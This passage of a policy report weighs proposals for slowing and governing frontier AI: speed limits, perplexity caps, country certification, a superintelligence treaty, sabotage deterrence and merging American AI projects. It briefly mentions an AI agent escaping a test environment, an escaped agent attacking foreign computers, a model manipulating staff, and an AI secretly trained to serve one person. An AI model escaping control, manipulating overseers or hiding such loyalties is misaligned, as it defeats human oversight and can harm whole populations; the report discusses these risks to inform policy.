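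Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that the waivers would let a few powerful companies in one country decide how fast everyone's technology advances. He doesn't think such a group should write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

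These critics have identified a real conflict of interest, since a common speed limit tends to keep the leader ahead. The limit could still be a good idea, but the conflict is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set it. It would also have to cover developers like Moonshot, which no agreement among American companies can do.

### Amodei's ladder of international agreements

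For agreements with China and other authoritarian countries, Amodei lists four possibilities, starting with the one he considers easiest to reach:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.
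4. A large cut in the overall pace of AI development, or even a pause.

Agreements that are easier to sign can be harder to check. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated for two decades. An agreement to test models before release can miss a model that its developer uses only internally. A limit on the speed of AI self-improvement might require inspectors to follow a company's research day by day. A pause would be the hardest to negotiate, but inspectors could enforce it at known sites by cutting off the power.

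Amodei argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage when it slows AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works only if the limit binds both countries. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but required cooperation that was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

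In November, Amodei wrote that pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build it first. He proposed that American legislation include risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing.

### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety research improved.

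OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way of measuring this called perplexity. A language model gives a probability, *p*, to each possible next token, and perplexity describes how unsure the model is about text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give it 1/3, for a perplexity of 3. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

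A perplexity limit has a big advantage over a limit on compute, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A perplexity limit applies to the result of training, however little compute the developer used. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but isn't sure it's the right measure for pacing.

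Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw serious problems with a limit based on loss. Labs measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more capable without any change in its measured loss. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, and expects a limit on it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

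To estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for closed models, a fixed limit would slow progress significantly, so that what now takes a year would take about 1.9 years, or between 1.3 and 2.9. But developers under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, so these figures probably overstate the slowdown.

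Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. So a company can stop by itself for a while, but it's much less clear that OpenAI would stop at an agreed limit if it suspected a competitor of going past it.

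### Certifying countries instead of companies

A company needs its government to make rivals keep an agreement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes an international AI organisation that would rely on governments for enforcement. It would set minimum standards and certify whole countries. Its auditors would check whether the American and Chinese governments, for example, had adopted the standards into law and were enforcing them, rather than inspect OpenAI or DeepSeek directly.

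Countries that joined would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries AI chips and other inputs. This gives a government reason to regulate its developers, because its exporters need the certificate and its data centres need the chips.

The idea comes from existing organisations, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel. The United States checks whether other governments hold their airlines to those standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's safety rating. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained the higher rating in September 2023. Mexico's own officials fixed the problem, so the United States didn't have to enforce the standards inside Mexico.

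The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, does something similar by publishing lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. But in 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended Russia's membership without blacklisting the country, although Ukraine had asked it to. Large countries are harder to blacklist because they have allies and because other countries lose money by cutting them off.

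Certification is a good answer to the limits of jurisdiction because each government enforces the rules where it has the power to. It would work best on countries that want to sell AI products abroad and depend on imported chips, such as most of Europe. Refusing China a certificate would do much more harm to everyone, because China supplies many of the world's manufactured goods. If its factories use Chinese AI, other countries would have to prove which goods involved it or ban most of them.

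The proposal also covers only civilian AI. A secret military project has no exports to lose, and it could continue in a country whose commercial developers all passed their audits. Trade bans would also do little to stop people in certified countries from downloading open weights.

### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the full text of a much stricter proposed agreement. They think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. Their treaty would therefore stop governments and companies from building it until they could do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries under the treaty.

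The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs. GPT-4 used about 20 times that much, and Kimi K2 about three times. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs would need monitoring. Developers could keep using existing models but couldn't add more than 10²³ FLOPs of training to them.

To enforce these limits, governments would move any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, into registered and monitored data centres. At the speed assumed for H100s earlier in this report, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs, but only 18 days to reach 10²². The treaty can therefore exempt very small groups of chips, as long as better algorithms don't make such small runs dangerous.

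The draft therefore also restricts research. It would ban work that brings superintelligence closer, such as the search for more efficient training methods, and work that makes the agreement harder to verify. Such research leaves few traces, so governments would have to rely on laws, interviews, whistleblowers and spies. The restriction would also interfere with ordinary science to a degree that no arms control treaty has attempted.

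The penalties apply to countries outside the treaty as well as to members that cheat. They start with measures such as trade restrictions and could escalate to sabotage or military attacks on AI facilities. The drafters accept this because they think a single project anywhere could kill people everywhere. A country that thinks the danger is small would see these penalties as permission for the United States and China to bomb its data centres.

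The researchers admit that the treaty would delay AI's benefits, hurt companies and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The United States would also give up its technological lead. They don't think the political will for such an agreement exists yet. They mainly argue that racing would be worse, and if they are right about the danger, these drawbacks are small. Someone who puts the risk at 1% over the next century could reasonably prefer almost any of the lighter proposals.

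### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Countries might also restrain each other without signing anything. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the chief executive of Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival build an AI that could dominate it. If every country knows this, none has much to gain by trying to build one.

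They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country might begin by spying on a rival project. It could then spoil training runs with cyberattacks, damage a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To keep a crisis from getting out of hand, countries would make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what they are doing. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later recommended that the US government adopt deterrence, chip controls, and measures to keep American AI competitive.

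Sabotage is faster than sanctions, since a cyberattack can hit a training run before it finishes. The country that carries it out is also protecting itself, so it doesn't have to persuade many other governments to act.

Critics doubt that countries would know when to attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the visible signs of progress, such as chips and data centres, can mislead. Countries might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake an ordinary expansion for a bid for dominance. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

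In the nuclear case, each side threatens to retaliate after an act that nobody could miss, but under MAIM a country would have to strike first, on evidence that may be wrong. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence has never required perfect information. That's true, but false alarms nearly led to disaster more than once during the Cold War, and a failed training run could easily look like an attack.

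Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if a run is corrupted, they may lose only the work done since the last good copy. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on enriching uranium.

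Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The American government discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Now that it can, an attack on a Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous. So would a Chinese attack on one in Texas, which American supporters of MAIM would have to accept as part of the bargain.

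### Why detection isn't enforcement

A penalty deters a government only if the government expects to suffer it. Suppose a country would gain 100 from a violation and lose 300 from the penalty. Inspectors have a 90% chance of catching the violation, but if they do, there is only a 20% chance that other countries will impose the penalty. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 300 = 54, which is less than the gain, so the country cheats. Perfect inspectors would raise the expected loss only to 60. If the other countries were 50% likely to act, the expected loss would be 135 with the original inspectors, which is enough to deter the country.

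Much research on AI agreements aims to improve detection. This helps because nobody can punish a violation they don't know about, and clear evidence makes it easier to get others to act. But if the United States or China broke an agreement, a lack of willingness to punish them would probably be a bigger obstacle than detection. Both have nuclear weapons and can veto UN Security Council action, and other countries depend on them for trade.

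India and Pakistan show that penalties against nuclear powers can be short-lived. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries after they tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted their help after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, even though India had kept its nuclear weapons.

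Ending the agreement is the most credible penalty, because a country doesn't need anyone's permission to start racing again. Whether the penalty works depends on how fast the agreement allows projects to go. Suppose the leader is *G* months ahead and both projects agree to slow to a fraction *r* of full speed. If the follower secretly continues at full speed, it catches up after *G*/(1 − *r*) months.

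| Agreed speed | Time to close a 3-month gap | Time to close an 8-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | 6 months | 16 months |
| A quarter of full speed | 4 months | About 11 months |
| Complete pause | 3 months | 8 months |

The leader has to discover the cheating and speed up again before then. This supports Amodei's claim that a moderate speed limit gives up less strategic advantage than a pause, and it gives a leader some reason to accept a limit while it's well ahead. The times in the table are probably too short, because a secret project would have fewer chips and couldn't openly hire staff or sell its model.

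The threat to race again is a weak deterrent against cheating by the leader. If the limit is half speed and the leader ignores it for six months, it gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress on the follower. The follower can return to full speed in response, but this only stops the gap from growing. China would therefore need some other reason to trust a speed limit while American companies are in front, and if the race is decisive, China might have only months to find one.

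Sanctions are usually too slow to enforce an agreement between rival projects. A country with enough chips for its next model can finish training it before a trade embargo hurts. Sabotage could stop the training in time, but a government might reasonably doubt that its rival would risk a war. Cutting off chips falls between sanctions and sabotage. The threat is credible because the United States already does this, but it doesn't hurt a country that breaks the agreement until that country needs more chips.

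### Paying countries to comply

Rewards avoid some of these problems. A government can stop delivering a reward without attacking anyone, and it can deliver the reward in instalments so that any party that cheats always stands to lose the rest.

Governments have used rewards with mixed results. The 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium plants promised it two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted eight years, a long time by the standards of AI. But the reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium instead.

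The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is more encouraging. It bans trade in the damaging chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and a fund created in 1990 helps poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production without being threatened with force, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The stakes were much lower than in AI, though, because cheap substitutes existed and no country could expect to gain world dominance by making the banned chemicals.

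For AI, the obvious reward is chips. A government could supply them in batches, for use in data centres that inspectors can monitor, as long as the recipient country keeps to its limits. It could also offer safety research, investment or cheap access to the leading models. But most of these rewards also make the recipient a stronger competitor, and a country that cheats still has the chips already delivered.

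American policy currently makes such a bargain hard to offer. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety without relaxing export controls, and many in Congress agree, so China couldn't expect the best chips in return for complying. Even an offer of chips may not tempt China. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that chips Washington had licensed for sale to China still weren't reaching buyers there.

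The United States may have smaller concessions to offer than a shipment of chips. It could accept the same inspections as China, or limit its own projects first by a small amount. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, that reassurance might be worth more than the chips.

### Where the United States and China stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Stan reported that they talked about guardrails at the first, in Beijing in May, but signed nothing.

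Trump and Xi agreed at their September meeting in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei's November essay praises steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and links to the White House fact sheet that describes them. The fact sheet is a written American account, not a treaty or a joint text.

A hotline is a modest but useful measure. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the US government could use it to tell China quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack. This would matter even more if both countries were threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

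Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

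Bessent's version is broader than what the two countries have put in writing before, because "military decisions" could cover everything from launching a missile to ordering spare parts. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Trump also said in November that the countries needed "joint guardrails", without giving details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

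None of these announcements sets a penalty, lets inspectors into a data centre or limits how either country trains AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained open after Shenzhen.

Some American researchers want to build on the new dialogue anyway. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the two countries should start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though nobody should expect a treaty. IFP wants the two countries to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

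The talks also need people on each side who can make and keep a technical agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The American system is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to run it. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and doesn't expect it to end in a single arms control treaty.

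## Would merging the projects of one country or alliance help?

The big advantage of a merger over an international agreement is that a government could order it without asking its rivals. The idea already has supporters. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially.

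### The case for one American project

Suppose the leading American AI company is one month ahead of the next American one and three months ahead of the best Chinese one. It can spend about a month on extra precautions before it loses the lead. If the United States merged the frontier work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the merged project could spend about three months, because its nearest competitor would be in China.

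A single project could also set one rule for when to stop and keep to it, which is harder for companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government that owned the project could order it to halt, and officials would have one research programme to watch instead of three.

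Security might improve too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes gaps in the labs' defences that would let a competent adversary easily obtain their secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major labs assume China has probably already got in. Stronger security would slow the labs down, and they don't want to fall behind their competitors. A project with no domestic rival could accept the delay more easily.

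But the government could get most of these benefits without a merger. It can enforce its rules in California, though not in Beijing, so it could give all three companies the same safety floor, security standard and speed limit. This makes the argument from the limits of enforcement much weaker inside one country than between countries. To be justified, a national merger has to be better than good national regulation, or at least better than whatever regulation Congress is likely to pass.

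### Less racing at home, perhaps more with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest analysis of the question. "Western" here mostly means American. The paper examines how a merger would change racing, the concentration of power, and information security (protecting model weights and other secrets from theft).

A merger would reduce racing between American companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation might have slowed the separate companies anyway. Competition also sometimes encourages safety. Companies look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable products, all of which a monopoly has less reason to do.

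The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down later, so speeding up now could reduce racing overall. Pooling the companies' compute might create such a lead, but the project would get this boost only once. If three equal companies each triple their compute every year, combining them gives the project as much compute as each would have had a year later, but its compute then grows no faster than before.

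China might also speed up in response. The table shows what an American lead of three months would become a year after the merger. A speed of 1 is the pace before the merger, and the other speeds are invented.

| What happens | American speed | Chinese speed | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 1 | US by 3 months |
| Pooled compute speeds up the US | 1.25 | 1 | US by 6 months |
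| China speeds up just as much | 1.25 | 1.25 | US by 2.4 months |
| Bureaucracy slows the US and China speeds up | 0.9 | 1.25 | China by about 1.3 months |

In the third row, the gap in capability is the same as at the start, but a faster China can close it sooner.

Forethought worries that if the US merged its AI projects, China might merge its own, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

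The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* helps explain why China might react strongly to a merger. The more Washington tries to deny China frontier AI, the more Beijing will see American labs as part of a national security project. In June 2026, reports suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A merger under government control would confirm Beijing's suspicions.

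According to the article, though, China is unlikely to seize its own labs. Beijing can already steer them through procurement, registration rules and the allocation of compute, and a takeover could drive away the engineers it needs. China might therefore respond by giving several competing companies more money and chips, which could be faster than copying the American merger.

### Who controls the only project?

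Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company has today, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also probably be closer to the White House, since a president with limited time for AI could focus on one project instead of several.

Competition also spreads AI's benefits. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals that release theirs, whereas a monopoly can hold back its best models or charge high prices for them. If those models were far more capable than anything else available, everyone outside the project would become much weaker relative to it.

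In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. People who attempt a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but very capable AI could do much of the work those people do. Someone inside the project might secretly train the AI to serve one person while it appears to serve the public. This would be easier to hide because fewer outside experts would be able to examine the AI.

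Supporters of a merger can reply that power over frontier AI is already very concentrated. Belfield describes centralisation as a move from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. If one company is going to pull far ahead anyway, a public project with legal limits might be safer than leaving the lead to that company.

Forethought thinks governments could stop a company from pulling that far ahead. They could make the leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms).

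A government could write similar protections into the charter of a single project. But if the project ignored its charter, customers would have no competitor to switch to. Forethought hasn't seen a convincing plan for making such a project follow its rules once it is very powerful.

### Fewer places to steal from

The simplest security argument for merging is that it leaves foreign spies fewer targets. If they have a 30% chance each year of stealing any one company's weights, and the three companies' chances are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights in a given year is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. For a single project with the same defences, it is 30%.

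But spies would try harder, and probably earlier, to steal from a single project. If their extra effort raised the chance of theft above 66%, the merger would have increased the risk. The government could also protect the companies separately. If it reduced each company's risk to 10%, the chance that at least one had its weights stolen would be 27%, slightly lower than the risk for a single project with ordinary defences.

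A merger would leave fewer security systems to attack, but a very large project might have more people and buildings to secure than the separate companies did. Forethought guesses that a merger would do more to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has both the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

The security measures needed to protect against a hostile state are also unpleasant to work under. Belfield describes government facilities where staff undergo intrusive background checks, need permission to travel abroad, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. These conditions would make it harder to recruit researchers and would slow their work.

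A merged project might exclude some of the best researchers. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, a large fraction of frontier researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. A secure national project would probably exclude many of them, and some might take their knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

### A tentative no

Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, but calls this very uncertain. It thinks how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

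Several critics replied that this conclusion depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals, below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of losing control by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 10%. If the chance of losing control were 10% without the merger, merging would reduce it by two percentage points, less than the five points added to the risk of dictatorship. If it were 50%, merging would reduce it by ten points. Someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would favour the merger whenever the chance of losing control without it was above 25%.

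Another reply is that every extra project is another opportunity for a fatal mistake. If each project has a 10% chance of building an AI that nobody can control, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent projects will build one. Defenders of having several projects answer that more projects also mean more chances to discover how to build AI safely. If each has a 40% chance of finding a good method, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five will find one.

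The second calculation helps only if the other projects adopt the method before one of them makes a fatal mistake. Racing companies might not, especially if the method is slow or expensive. But a government could require them to, so the disagreement is again partly about how well regulation works.

Critics also doubted that several projects could be as secure as one, because a thief needs to steal from only the least secure one. In reply, a defender of having several projects guessed that the US government could protect two to five of them at the fourth level of RAND's five-level security scale, and perhaps at the fifth. Several projects might therefore be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure.

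One argument against a merger is that a president could put someone in charge who doesn't understand the dangers or doesn't care about them. With several companies, a reckless leader would control only part of the work.

### Safety rules for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should merge its projects, but sets out how to make a government project safer if it does. Pauses are the most detailed part of the plan:

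1. Any member of the technical staff who sees an extreme and imminent danger can ask a designated colleague to stop the training run. That colleague rotates and has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. The staff member then explains the decision to separate audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. If the danger seems real, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
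4. Training resumes only if the developers give the board a convincing safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough.

Toyota's factories work in a similar way. Anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a defect.

The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it the legal power to block large training runs and risky internal uses of a model. One team would estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and another would check whether managers were following the rules. Analysts who track Chinese projects would work separately from the people building the AI, because the builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The analysts would also prepare plans for a stolen model, a Chinese breakthrough, a threat of war and a coup from inside the project.

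Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more capable than today's, and accepts that a project following these rules would therefore probably have to pause. But if a Chinese competitor were three months behind, the president would be under enormous pressure to overrule the board. A board with powers from Congress could resist that pressure better than one that only gave advice.

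Forethought mentions a design that tries to combine the advantages of one project and many. A central project would run safety tests and do all the pre-training, which is the first and often the largest stage of training. It would then have to share its models with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The companies wouldn't race to do bigger pre-training runs, and customers could still choose between companies.

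This would limit the project's power over customers, but its staff would have the most capable models before anyone else. They would probably use AI agents for their research, so the project could become very powerful without selling anything. The companies could also keep racing in the later stages of training, and Kaplan found the same gap in OpenAI's perplexity limit.

### A partnership of allies

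Belfield prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies to a purely American project. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and receive different levels of access, while the United States stays in charge. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The table gives Belfield's ranking of the three kinds of project, where 1 is best.

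| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. Belfield supports centralisation, yet ranks a national project last on three of the seven properties. Other countries might fear that its owner would use it against them, and its own leaders could misuse it at home. An alliance would find it harder to plan a surprise attack, since several governments would have to agree or at least keep quiet.

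Belfield's plan has five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership trains a frontier model on those chips, ideally to unusually high safety standards.
3. If that goes well, it builds a bigger cluster for each new generation.
4. It absorbs the remaining companies. No law would forbid them to train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Companies could buy older chips and build on the partnership's models.
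5. It negotiates with adversaries.

The fourth phase relies on the partners' control of most of the chip supply chain. But Belfield expects each new generation to take one to two years, so a partnership that began in 2027 probably wouldn't absorb the remaining companies before about 2030. People who expect superintelligence sooner would need a faster plan.

Allies would also have limited power. Belfield rejects voting as too likely to produce gridlock, and expects the United States to consult its partners and then decide. They could complain or leave. Some have leverage because the project would need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips. In theory they could withhold these and build their own project, but the allies in East Asia depend on American military protection.

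That may not be enough for countries that worry about losing access to frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders need both access to the most powerful cyber tools and independent control of them. A partner with a vote, or with its own copy of the weights, would be safer from an order like the one against Fable 5 than a partner with only a right to be consulted.

### Leaving the companies private

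*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues against both nationalisation and an inter-governmental project. It proposes that companies continue to develop AGI under government regulation, and that people, pension funds and governments worldwide be able to buy their shares. Even rivals such as China could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. The United States would promise not to nationalise the companies or force out foreign investors.

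The host government could still block a dangerous model or shut down development until a company met its safety standards. Bostrom wants both the company and the government to have substantial power, so that neither can easily act alone. Nationalisation would give the government the company's power as well as its own.

Bostrom also thinks a nationalised project would be less fair than it sounds. Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population, so the other 95.8% would have no say. Bostrom compares the models using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If every American had an equal share in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom roughly estimates the coefficient for the world's shareholdings at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

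This comparison makes shareholder control look slightly better than it is. An American with no savings has a vote that counts as much as a billionaire's, but would have no influence over a company. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence over a company, but thinks they would have even less over an American government project.

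The plan's main attraction is that it gives rivals a stake in the leading company. If China owned part of the company, its officials would have a reason not to sabotage it, and perhaps slightly less reason to race. Bostrom doesn't expect this to persuade China to give up its own projects, because owning shares wouldn't protect it if the United States restricted exports of the best models.

The promise not to nationalise is also hard to believe, because a future president could break it during a crisis, when it would matter most. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres over several countries, or fitting them with switches that turn them off unless enough governments regularly send their approval. Either measure would make the promise more credible, but the United States is unlikely to give foreign governments so much power over its most important technology.

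Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, the government could license only one company and let it buy the others. So his case for open global investment is mostly an argument against state ownership, and someone could accept it and still want a merger.

### When the regulator owns the project

A government can fine or shut down a private company that breaks a safety rule, but if the government's own project breaks the rule, the officials who should enforce it may work for the same president who wants the model finished.

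The United States has tried this arrangement before. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought these jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and made a separate agency responsible for regulating civilian nuclear safety. The weapons plants still largely regulated themselves. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. The raid shows that one part of a government can act against another, but the plant had been operating for more than 35 years by then.

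A 2016 study by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that public American power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to receive a penalty. A secret AI project is very different from a water utility, but the conflict of interest in a government regulating its own project would probably be stronger.

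Secrecy makes outside oversight harder. Harry Truman learned about the Manhattan Project only after he became president, and only a few people in Congress knew of it. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, also exempt military AI, so a company that became part of the armed forces could escape rules it has to follow today.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes, as a partial remedy, that every programme deploying frontier AI keep a register of its decisions. Governments could classify a record's contents but not its existence, so Congress or a court would at least know what to ask for. Hastings-Woodhouse's board and auditors would also help, though they would still depend on the government to respect their independence.

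A merger would also remove the people best able to check the project's claims. In the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's researchers found the weakness, and Anthropic tested other companies' models in its own defence. If one project had all the frontier models, outsiders would have nothing comparable to test. An engineer who disagreed with the project's managers also couldn't move to another frontier project in the country.

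The government can also have this conflict of interest without a merger. In June, President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). If it did, a safety rule that delayed their models would reduce the value of its investment.

Full nationalisation still seems unlikely. Belfield estimates that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would lead to long court cases. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will instead gradually take more control over private labs. According to an article in the Cairo Review, this has begun. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary 30-day process for showing the government new models before release, and the article predicts that further steps, such as restrictions on who can use the models,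 will come long before any takeover.

Some people oppose even this. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes calls for central management or public ownership as a familiar reaction to powerful new technologies. But control without ownership at least leaves several companies that can criticise the government and each other. In February, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use even after the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. The managers of a government project would have had much less freedom to refuse. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard expects more conflicts like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

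### Rivals abroad

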